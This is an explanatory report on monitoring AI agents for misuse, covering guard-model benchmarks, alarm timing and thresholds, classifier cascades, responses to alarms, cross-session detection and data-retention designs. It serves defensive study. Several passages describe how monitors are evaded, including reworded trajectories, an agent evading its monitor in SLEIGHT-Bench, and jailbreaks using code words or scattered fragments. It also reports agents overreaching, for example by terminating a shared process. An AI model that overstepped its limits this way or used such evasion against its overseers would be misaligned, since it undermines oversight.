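The guard models did reasonably well on decomposition. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 with its own categories and 0.93 with categories written for the benchmark, and Qwen3Guard had 0.90. Gemma 4 scored 0.95 on the same trajectories when it judged the latest action in context. The gap was much wider on injection, where the guards scored 0.63 to 0.80 and Gemma scored 0.99. None of the guards had a category for an agent that follows instructions from someone other than its user.

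Size doesn't explain the difference. A general Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters (the weights in its network) scored 0.94 on decomposition, slightly above Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion. But the guard gave one short verdict per judgement, while the general model wrote five separate answers for the researchers to average. For a provider that has to check every step of every run, the saving in computation may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

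Other comparisons favour general models over specialised ones. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing guards on trajectories with several tool calls, and general-purpose models outperformed the specialised guards. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used the BELLS benchmark to compare general models with specialised products on chat prompts. Simply asking a general model whether a prompt was harmful worked better than the specialised products tested.

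*TraceSafe* attributes a monitor's success mostly to how well it can read the structured data in tool calls. Pramod and colleagues dispute this, because presenting each message to their guards as a separate turn changed the AUC by at most 0.02. They think the problem is the guards' categories. Their test doesn't rule out *TraceSafe*'s explanation, since a model could still have trouble reading the data inside a tool call however the messages are arranged. Both comparisons may become outdated as more guards are trained on agent trajectories.

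### When the alarm comes

AUC doesn't measure timing, so a monitor gets full credit for an alarm raised after the money is gone. Pramod and colleagues measured timing by counting how often a monitor's first alarm fell inside the harm window.

One trajectory in the benchmark has 72 messages, numbered from 0. At message 14 the agent drafts an email to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email. It then collects the passwords, logs in as an employee and, at message 68, emails the company's financial data to the attacker. The harm window runs from the commitment at message 25 to the theft at message 68. An alarm at message 14 counts as early because a draft hasn't yet hurt anybody, and an alarm at message 71 is too late. Most windows are shorter than this one, with a median of 10 messages for decomposition and two for injection.

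With Gemma 4, the monitors that judged actions placed their first alarm inside the window in 33% to 50% of harmful decompositions. Those figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose each monitor's alarm threshold using the same trajectories on which they scored it. When they set the thresholds on separate harmless trajectories, the range fell to between 21% and 38%. The table gives these more realistic results for the four monitors described above:

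| Monitor | Early | Inside the window | Late | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest message, judges the action | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Everything so far, judges overall intent | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Everything so far, judges the latest action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Selected quotes, judges the agent's behaviour | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

Nearly all the mistimed alarms came before the window opened. When the user is dishonest, the provider may want an early alarm. Pramod and colleagues found that 18 of the 21 early alarms they examined were on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or looking for a target's passwords. Two were on steps that were already harmful, where the benchmark's label was late, and one had no basis. In most of these cases, stopping the agent at the alarm would have prevented the harm.

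The monitor that judged overall intent got a low score partly because it judged the user's messages as well as the agent's, and often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers counted only its scores for the agent's messages, using the more optimistic thresholds, its share inside the window rose from 17% to 41%, close to the 43% for the monitor that judged the latest action.

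Early alarms are a bigger concern for honest users whose work involves the same preparation. For example, a company that trains its staff to recognise deceptive emails has to draft some. The benchmark's harmless decomposition trajectories are ordinary tasks, so a monitor could stay within its false-alarm limit on the benchmark and still interrupt this company regularly.

### Alarms on refused requests

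Pramod and colleagues use the copies that end in a refusal, which they call refusal twins, to test whether a monitor responds to what the agent does or to how bad the conversation sounds. They made three from each of 548 harmful trajectories. In one of the three, the agent refuses at the point where it would have made its first harmful commitment, so it never takes a step the benchmark counts as harmful.

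On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these earliest refusals, although the researchers had chosen thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless trajectories. The monitors were again reacting early to preparation. The alarms came from earlier steps that the refused and completed versions shared, and almost never from the refusal itself.

Another problem with the monitors that judged overall intent was that they flagged 82% to 99% of the earliest refusals on the nine models with a usable threshold. On nearly all the models, they gave the refusal message an average suspicion score of 8 or more out of 10. An agent that refuses usually explains that the requests look like fraud, and the monitor treats that explanation as evidence of fraud.

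Pramod and colleagues count all these as false positives, because the agent was about to refuse and the alarm prevented nothing. That is right for a monitor meant to block actions. But the user in each case did have a harmful goal, and a provider deciding whether to suspend an account would want to know about the attempt. The provider could record such alarms without sending each one to a reviewer.

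### Limits of the benchmark

Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' actions and tool results in the benchmark, so the trajectories may contain patterns that real runs don't. The researchers also showed Gemma the harmful goal while it wrote the decompositions, and as a result the agent sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked for it. When they rewrote 50 harmful trajectories without showing Gemma the goal, one monitor's results barely changed. This suggests that the leak had little effect on that monitor, but it doesn't rule out other leaks.

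The timing results depend on where the harm window starts. For decomposition, a language model, Claude Opus 5, labelled the message where it starts. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same trajectories and marked the same message in 27 of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all.

The benchmark also has no attacker who adapts to the monitor. In a small extra test, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4 reword trajectories that a monitor had caught, without changing the harmful actions. At the thresholds used for the main results, the reworded trajectories evaded the monitor that judged the latest action in none of 40 injection cases and one of 40 decomposition cases. A real user could also choose different actions. The researchers point to SLEIGHT-Bench, a 2026 test in which the agent itself tries to evade its monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor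 using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials of each.

Most of the monitors had a usable threshold at the benchmark's 10% limit on false positives, but that limit is too loose for most services. Three of the Gemma monitors were each tested against both decomposition and injection, and at a stricter limit of 2%, only one of these six cases had a usable threshold. In the other five, more than 2% of harmless trajectories received the highest possible score, so no threshold can separate them from the harmful ones.

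## Setting the alarm threshold and the response

Even a false-positive rate of 1% is hard to live with on a service where misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles a million agent sessions, 100 of which are misuse, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 90 of the misuse sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. In general:

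precision = (m × recall) / (m × recall + (1 − m) × false-positive rate)

Here m is the share of sessions that are misuse. The monitor is 90 times as likely to flag a misuse session as a harmless one (90% ÷ 1%), so an alarm is evidence of misuse. But the odds against misuse are 9,999 to 1 before an alarm and still about 111 to 1 after it. For half of its alarms to be correct, a monitor with the same recall would have to raise only one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless sessions.

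A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the provider sends every flagged session to another monitor with the same two rates. If the monitors' errors were independent, the second would flag 81 of the 90 misuse sessions and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, for a precision of 45%. At ten minutes per alarm, human reviewers' work would fall from about 1,680 hours to 30. However, the provider would miss nine more misuse sessions, which would lower recall to 81%.

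Both monitors often flag the same legitimate work, though. If the second monitor cleared only half of the false alarms, precision would rise to just 1.6%.

### Alarms inside one company

Snowflake, a cloud data company, found a similar imbalance when it tested a detector on internal data. The detector reads whole trajectories and looks mainly for people using agents for cyber misuse. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, confirmed 21 detections and judged 561 to be authorised engineering or security work. They classed two more as candidates and wanted further context on the other 26.

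Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if every unsettled case was real. Precision for misuse alone was lower, because the 21 confirmed cases include some in which agents exceeded their users' requests. Snowflake warns that these results don't measure accuracy in production, since the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The results also can't be used to estimate how much misuse the detector missed, because the reviewers looked only at sessions it had flagged.

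Most false alarms came from work that resembles an attack, such as permission checks, troubleshooting and defensive security reviews. The detector's confidence was a poor indicator of which alarms were correct, so raising the threshold might not have removed many false ones. Reviewers had to look at the original request, the agent's actions, their outcome and any evidence of permission.

Snowflake also mentions an accuracy of 98.2% for the fast models it is considering for the detector's next phase. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly, and it is misleading when misuse is rare. In the invented example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

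In another post, Snowflake describes a two-stage engine whose automated check uses some of the context that reviewers have. A small model screens every trajectory, and a larger reasoning model assesses the flagged ones using information such as the user's role and what they are authorised to do. Snowflake tried the engine for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from its own security testers. The engine first found potentially risky activity for every tester, but it issued no alerts after taking their permissions into account.

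That result is encouraging on false alarms, but it doesn't show that the engine catches misuse, because Snowflake reports no known misuse among those sessions. An insider who abused their own permissions might also look authorised.

Snowflake ran a separate trial on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, and the engine flagged three people. One flag was correct, but it concerned an agent that had overreached by terminating a process for everyone using a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled network enumeration (listing the machines and services on a network), so the trial confirmed no misuse by a person.

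To look for missed cases, Snowflake had three reasoning models review every trace, including those the engine had cleared, and sent the traces they disagreed on to people. This is a better check than reviewing only the alarms, but it would miss any case that all three models wrongly cleared.

Snowflake now runs the engine on about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36, which a small team could read.

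### Calibrating on harmless traffic

A monitor usually produces a score, and the provider has to choose what score triggers an alarm. A common method is to calibrate on harmless traffic. The provider decides what false-positive rate it can tolerate, scores a large sample of harmless sessions, and sets the threshold so that only that share scores above it. With 100,000 sessions and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score. The provider then measures recall at that threshold on known cases of misuse.

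This order makes sense because providers have plenty of ordinary traffic and few confirmed cases of misuse. Real traffic will contain some undetected misuse, but this makes little difference when misuse is rare. In the invented case, a threshold that flags 0.1% of all sessions raises 1,000 alarms. At most 100 of them can be correct, so the false-positive rate is between 0.09% and 0.1%.

Estimating a monitor's false-positive rate requires a large sample. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first generation of classifiers against jailbreaks raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce only two or three false alarms in a sample of that size. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within about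 a fifth of its value, a provider needs around 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 sessions.

A fixed threshold can also become outdated when the mix of traffic changes. Suppose 1% of a provider's traffic is legitimate security work, and the monitor flags 5% of that work and 0.05% of everything else. The overall false-positive rate is about 0.1%. If the provider signs up several security firms and security work grows to 5% of traffic, the overall rate rises to about 0.3%. The false-positive rate for each kind of session is unchanged, but there are about three times as many false alarms, and most of them fall on the new customers.

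A threshold calibrated on one kind of traffic can produce a different refusal rate on another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated two classifier systems at Anthropic to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, about half as much despite the same calibration. The rate can also exceed the target on technical work, which triggered Fable 5's classifiers far more often than average use did.

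A provider can avoid some of these surprises by running the monitor on live traffic before letting it intervene. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month with the final version of their system. Customers can do it too. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails* describes a mode that only logs detections, so administrators can evaluate the guardrails before turning on blocking. The provider has to recalibrate when its customers or its model change, and it should check the rate for each main kind of work as well as the average.

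### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A monitor that only passes sessions to another check can have a much lower threshold than one that blocks them. This is the idea behind a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and an expensive one judges only what the cheap check flags. The average cost is:

cost per session = cost of the cheap check + (share escalated × cost of the expensive check)

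Cunningham and colleagues developed such a cascade for chats about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started from an earlier design with two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's reply. Each was trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what content is allowed.

Testers found that they could get around the earlier design by scattering a forbidden question among harmless pieces of code for the model to reassemble, or by having the model use code words, such as "food flavourings" for dangerous chemicals. Jailbreaks like these also made the model less capable. Its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one jailbreak and to 49% with another. But the difference suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

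The researchers first replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with one that reads both together. A reply about food flavourings looks much more suspicious beside a prompt that uses their names as code words. The single classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute than the old pair.

They then put a smaller model in front of an updated version of the large classifier. The small model cost about a third as much to run and escalated about 10% of traffic to the large one. The cascade therefore cost roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything. The first stage reads all the traffic and accounts for more than three-quarters of the cascade's cost, so the best way to save more was to make that stage cheaper.

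The final version therefore uses an activation probe, which needs almost no compute, as its first stage. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the cascade uses about 0.055 times the compute of running that classifier on all traffic, roughly an eighth of what the previous version used.

Refusing all of the 5.5% of requests that are escalated would make the system unusable, but only about one in 110 of them ends in a refusal. The decision to refuse is based on a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%). Combining the two worked better than using either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

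The probe scores a reply while the model is still writing it, which makes long, harmless answers prone to false alarms. To reduce this risk, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word couldn't trigger it, and gave the most weight to the tokens it scored as most likely to be harmful.

The weighting is needed because each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose a harmful reply and a harmless one open with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. With the weighting, the probe can learn to give the paragraph a low score and raise the score only when harmful text appears. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, probes trained with neither change let the most attacks through.

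The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about such weapons.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
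| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But participants in the bounty programme hadn't found one for the previous cascade either, and expert testers outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

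The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate of its first published system. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that the researchers found for their own version of the earlier design. The final system refuses slightly more often than the cascade that preceded it.

In Anthropic's post, the 0.05% is a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all production traffic that was refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate is somewhat below 0.05%. Precision is unknown. A monitor that flagged 0.05% of the million sessions in the invented example would raise 500 alarms, and even if it caught all 100 misuse cases, its precision would be 20%.

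These results concern dangerous answers in chat, so they don't measure how well a cascade would stop an agent's harmful tool calls. Anthropic has since extended the cascade to Opus 5, a model that people use for agents. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads Opus 5's internal activity on every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, which judges the input and output. The checks cover everything Opus 5 reads, including files, search results and connected tools, so they can catch harm that only becomes apparent partway through a task. But a security analyst can also set them off by opening a file somebody else wrote.

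A cascade can catch only what its first stage escalates. If a probe scores each letter about new bank details as harmless, the larger model never compares the account numbers. For agents, the first stage needs either a very low threshold or a check across steps that takes little compute, such as a rule that counts how often the same account number appears under different company names.

Some providers use more compute to check more. OpenAI, for example, monitors all tool use by outside users of Astra for misaligned behaviour, and acknowledges that this takes "significant compute cost".

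### Choosing a response to an alarm

How sure a provider needs to be depends on what it will do when the alarm sounds. Let p be the probability that a flagged session is misuse, H the harm that a response would prevent, and C the cost of imposing that response on an honest user. The response is worthwhile on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a fraud does $5,000 of harm. Holding an email for ten minutes might cost an honest user $1, blocking it $20, and suspending the account for two days $1,000. The provider should hold the email if p, the probability of fraud, is above 0.02%, block it above 0.4%, and suspend the account above about 17%. An alarm from the single monitor in the invented case, with a precision of 0.9%, would justify a hold or a block. Only an alarm from the second check, with a precision of 45%, would justify a suspension.

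Sessions just above the threshold are less likely to be misuse than those far above it, so the provider should apply this test to each session's score rather than to all alarms as a group. The test also treats an honest user's loss as interchangeable with a victim's. A provider might reasonably refuse to suspend 100 innocent people to stop 81 guilty ones, even if doing so passes the test.

The table compares six responses by how soon they take effect and how easily the provider can reverse a mistake.

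| Response | Prevents the flagged action? | Delay for an honest user | Reversing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the tool call | Yes | Until the user finds another way | Allow the call later |
| Ask the user to confirm | Only if the user says no | Seconds, or longer if the user is away | Nothing to reverse |
| Switch to a weaker model | Only if the weaker model refuses or fails | Little | Return to the stronger model |
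| Make the model refuse more for this user | No, it affects later requests | None on most work | Restore the normal setting |
| Send to human review | Only if the system holds the action meanwhile | Minutes to days | Release the action |
| Suspend the account | No, except for steps still to come | Until the provider restores access | Restore access, though lost time stays lost |

Blocking a call is fast, but the user can try again with different wording and learns a little about the threshold each time. A mistaken block can also leave a long task half done. For example, an agent might tell twenty patients that their appointments have changed and then be unable to tell the rest.

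A dishonest user can simply confirm a harmful action, so approval from a second person is more useful. Snowflake's *Defending Your Enterprise at the Speed of AI* describes a feature, still in private preview, that requires two authorised administrators to approve critical security operations. Snowflake intends it to limit insider attacks and accidental destruction. It suits a company whose employee might misuse an agent. The invoice fraudster works alone, so the provider would have to supply the second person.

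Switching models after a block lets an honest user keep working. When Opus 5's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the system reruns the blocked request in the same conversation and displays a notice. Switching is on by default, but it doesn't apply to attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which the classifiers block outright.

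A provider can set a lower threshold for switching to an older model than for blocking, because a user switched by mistake only gets somewhat worse results. Switching makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's skill, for example at finding unknown vulnerabilities. It does little against the invoice fraud, because an older model can write and send a polite letter just as well. In that case, only the older model's own refusals can stop the fraud.

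Under the stricter setting for higher-risk accounts, Astra refuses more dual-use requests. OpenAI trained the model itself to apply this setting, so it can still judge each request on its content. The owner of such an account should notice no difference when asking for help with a spreadsheet.

This makes the setting suitable when evidence about a user is fairly weak, such as several alarms that no reviewer has confirmed. It mainly disadvantages people whose work is mostly dual-use. A penetration tester, for example, is more likely than most users to trigger alarms, and would then lose help with the requests that matter to her. The setting also works only on requests that look dual-use, so a flagged fraudster could probably still get the agent to send notices about new bank details.

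Human review is slower but can use evidence that no automated check has. In Snowflake's first system, reviewers can confirm a detection, clear it as legitimate or ask for more context. They must give a reason, and nobody can overwrite an earlier decision. Snowflake treats the detector's finding as the start of an investigation, not a conclusion about anyone's intent. The system also keeps failed checks visible for retry or review, which guards against silent failures like the one in Pramod and colleagues' tests.

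Privacy arrangements can limit who reviews alerts. Snowflake helped OpenAI design Private Safety Processing, which runs automated safety reviews without OpenAI retaining the customer's content. No one outside the customer's company reads that content. The customer investigates the alerts and chooses what to share. This works if a rogue employee is misusing the agent, but if a fraudster runs the company, the alerts may go to him.

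Suspension is the most disruptive response, because it stops all of a user's legitimate work along with the suspected misuse. Because precision can be low, a provider should normally have a person review the evidence before suspending a user. During the review, the provider can use a milder measure, such as the stricter refusal setting.

### Actions that nobody can undo

To stop a bank transfer, an email or the deletion of a backup, the response has to take effect before the harness executes the call. Blocking the call does this, and so does holding it until a reviewer or a second administrator approves it. The stricter refusal setting and suspension protect only against what the user does next. Switching to a weaker model can stop the action, but not reliably, since that model may go ahead with the same call.

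When the evidence is weak, holding an action is usually better than blocking it. A false alarm then delays an email slightly instead of stopping it altogether. Holding also leaves time for a slower, more accurate check. AEGIS, for example, pauses an agent for human review.

A provider can also make some actions reversible by briefly delaying all of them. Suppose the office agent's emails wait in a queue for ten minutes, and the agent writes all forty fraudulent letters in five minutes. The monitor can recognise the pattern at the fifth letter and cancel the first four before they are sent. Without the queue, those four letters would already have gone out, even if the alarm came inside the harm window. The delay would barely inconvenience an honest supplier, though a fraudster who knew about it could spread his letters over a week.

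When an action is easy to reverse, such as drafting an invoice or editing a file that has a saved earlier version, the provider can let the agent continue and review the session afterwards. This keeps reviewers free for cases where pausing the agent matters.

Delaying a legitimate command can do permanent harm. During a break-in, a hospital may need an agent to cut off an intruder's access within minutes, and that command could look to a monitor like an attack on the hospital's own accounts. If the monitor holds it for an hour, the intruder may have copied the patient records by then. For such customers, the provider would do better to establish their authority in advance and name someone on their staff who can release a held command at once.

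## Detecting misuse spread over many requests and accounts

A provider can hold, block or review an action only after something has flagged it. If a person splits a harmful goal into ordinary-looking parts, each part may go unflagged. When the invoice fraudster opens a new conversation for each firm, the model processes only one polite letter at a time, and so does any monitor that discards each request after checking it.

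Attackers already divide their work. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers split tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### What a monitor with memory adds

A monitor that keeps earlier requests can add up weak evidence. Suppose that 100 in every million users are fraudsters, and that a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as common among fraudsters as among honest users. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.5:

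odds of fraud after n requests = (1 / 9,999) × 1.5^n

| Requests of this kind | Odds multiplied by | Probability of fraud |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 25% |
| 40 | 11 million | 99.9% |

Real requests aren't independent, so these figures are exaggerated. A bookkeeper whose job is to send payment notices may well send forty of them, and a monitor that counted each one as independent evidence of misuse would soon flag her.

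Comparing requests with each other is more reliable than counting them. For example, a bookkeeper's letters all come from one company, while a fraudster's letters name forty suppliers but give the same bank account for all of them.

The monitor also has to group related requests. It can group conversations by account, but linking several accounts to one person is harder, and mistakenly linking two honest customers could make their combined activity look suspicious.

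### Judging a sequence as it grows

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor for harmful goals split into harmless-looking subtasks. Their dataset covers question answering, image generation and agent tasks. The split tasks got past GPT-4o's own refusals 87% of the time on average.

The monitor is a small language model with a carefully written prompt. It judges each new subtask together with everything that came before. The early subtasks may go through, but the monitor can stop the sequence once its purpose becomes clear. The best version had a defence success rate of 93%, higher than the reasoning model o3-mini achieved in the same role. The researchers also report a 90% reduction in cost and a 50% reduction in delay. In later tests, Pramod and colleagues also found that long reasoning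 adds little to a monitor of this kind.

Mixing random harmless requests into a sequence made the harmful purpose harder to recognise, but the sequential monitor still performed well. This is encouraging, although a person might choose requests that disguise the purpose better than random ones. The monitor's task was also easier than it would be in a provider's system, because the monitor received each set of subtasks as one sequence. Providers can't use the success rate to estimate how many false alarms to expect on ordinary traffic.

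Rereading the whole sequence at every step is practical for forty messages, but an account active for months may have far more text than a model can read at once.

### Summarising in layers

Anthropic had to deal with long histories when it released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, in October 2024. A request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described Anthropic's solution in February 2025:

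1. A language model condenses each interaction (a prompt and Claude's response) into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary records what the user wanted and any real-world outcome.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions.
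3. The model also assigns the pattern to a tier of harm, following definitions and examples from Anthropic. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which reports people should read.
4. If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they check the cited prompts and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

The random sample is a sensible precaution, because the model that wrote the report also chose the citations.

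The second layer, which reads the summaries, takes little extra compute. If an account has 300 interactions of 20,000 tokens each, summarising them requires reading 6 million tokens. If each summary has 300 tokens, reading all the summaries adds 90,000 tokens, or 1.5%.

This approach can also find harms that nobody anticipated. Anthropic gives the summariser a list of harms and also tells it to flag anything else overtly harmful. The summariser flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover.

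The second layer depends on the first summaries keeping the right details. Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. But they rated each summary only against its own interaction, and some details matter only in combination. For example, an account number looks unimportant in a single letter, but if the summaries omit it, the second layer can't detect that forty suppliers share it. It might still detect that one user is writing on behalf of forty companies.

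There is less evidence about the overall reports. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable indicators of how people were using the feature. They also measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' judgements, but don't give the figures. Because reviewers start from the report, they could easily miss a harmful pattern that it describes as harmless.

Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious misuse to find. Computer use was new and much less capable than it is now, so the result is a poor guide to what the same system would find today.

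Summaries work best for catching a user whose misuse continues. The agent will have sent the first letters before a reviewer has read the report, so a provider still needs a monitor that can stop individual tool calls.

### Keeping the records

A provider can compare requests only while it still has them, and many business customers have contracts that stop it from keeping them. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety checks for such customers are applied to each interaction individually.

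In April 2026, Anthropic completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, it made retention compulsory for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic now keeps all prompts and outputs for these models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, whose data Anthropic already kept for safety purposes.

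The rule depends on the model's capability, which makes sense for cyberattacks but less so for fraud, because a less capable model can write a polite letter. A fraudster inside a company with zero data retention could use such a model, and Anthropic would have no 30-day record in which to find the pattern. If an automated check flagged one of the fraudster's requests, Anthropic would have some material, because its *API and data retention* allows it to keep flagged sessions for up to two years even under zero data retention.

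Retention puts privacy at risk. A month of an agent's work at a bank or a hospital may include client files, medical records and unpublished results, and every extra copy is something an intruder could steal or an employee could read. Some customers also have legal duties, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many firms have strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Storing data with a new supplier can also oblige a firm to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts.

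Anthropic expected resistance to the policy. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes the company's warning that it would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same. Customers did object, and OpenAI continued to offer zero data retention on its most advanced models.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

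Anthropic responded by keeping the records but letting the customer store them. It announced this arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September 2026, after working on the design with more than 100 customers, and opened a public beta on 23 November.

The customer provides storage in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit logs. Anthropic's automated system analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic for patterns across sessions and accounts, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data.

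When the system detects a possible problem, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, the report contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, and companies can feed it into their existing security alert software. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the prompts or responses.

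This arrangement works particularly well when credentials are stolen. If an intruder is using a bank's account to plan attacks, the bank wants to stop it and can tell more easily than Anthropic that none of its staff made those requests.

However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that flags go to the customer, who has to review them because nobody at Anthropic reads them. That could be a lot of work if the flags are as imprecise as the alarms from Snowflake's first detector. Anthropic's announcement includes no recall or false-positive rate, so a bank can't use it to estimate how many reviewers it will need.

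Reviewers may also need to do extra work to read the evidence. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored safety records, which may include the model's reasoning, are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Reviewers would presumably have to match the transcript numbers to the company's other logs.

Anthropic also gives up its ability to check the outcome. If a security team wrongly dismisses a case, Anthropic has only the team's report and its own alert to go on. It accepts this so that it can monitor customers who might otherwise refuse to let anyone keep their data. Whether that is a good trade depends on how honest and careful those customers are.

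The scans examine stored records, so they add to the real-time safeguards without replacing them.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, the system that Snowflake helped it design, in August 2026. Like Anthropic's system, it looks for patterns across related interactions, such as a user who repeatedly probes the safeguards or several accounts that appear to be working together. The main differences from Anthropic's system concern storage and what happens after an alert:

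| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure or, in an option under development, OpenAI's |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer, when OpenAI stores the content |
| What the AI company receives | An alert and monitoring data, without the transcripts | The category and severity of the activity, without the content |
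| What the customer does | Reviews the case and reports back | Investigates, and can appeal against enforcement |
| Stage of release | Public beta from November 2026 | Tests with early customers in August 2026, with a wider release planned from September |

OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to take action against a customer. It may therefore have to restrict an account based on a signal that none of its staff can verify. An honest customer can appeal by explaining what it was doing, but may have to disclose some of the content that the system was meant to keep private. A security firm under a confidentiality agreement with a client might not be allowed to disclose it.

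Neither design is completely private. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps flagged images for people to review even under zero data retention. In both systems, software also analyses the content of everything it covers, and customers have to trust that the software reports only what the company says it does.

### Activity the monitor never receives

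A monitor can only compare requests that are in its records. Anthropic's announcement gives no length for the rolling window, but if the customer keeps records for only 30 days, a monitor working from them can't connect activity more than 30 days apart. A longer window would catch slower misuse, but it would also mean holding everyone's data for longer.

Storing each customer's records in its own account, under its own keys, may create another gap, because Anthropic's system probably can't compare the contents of one company's requests with another's. If someone used stolen credentials from several companies, each company's security team would investigate only its own part of the misuse. Anthropic could compare the timing and categories of the alerts, but those are much weaker evidence than the requests themselves.

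Some of Anthropic's own services are outside the system too. Exame reports that on the Claude Platform the system covers requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for sending requests to Claude. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service that stores an agent's sessions. Anthropic still keeps records from these services. It keeps batch data for 29 days, for instance, and normally keeps the agents' transcripts until the customer deletes them. But a company that wants to see a whole pattern has to combine these records with the rest.

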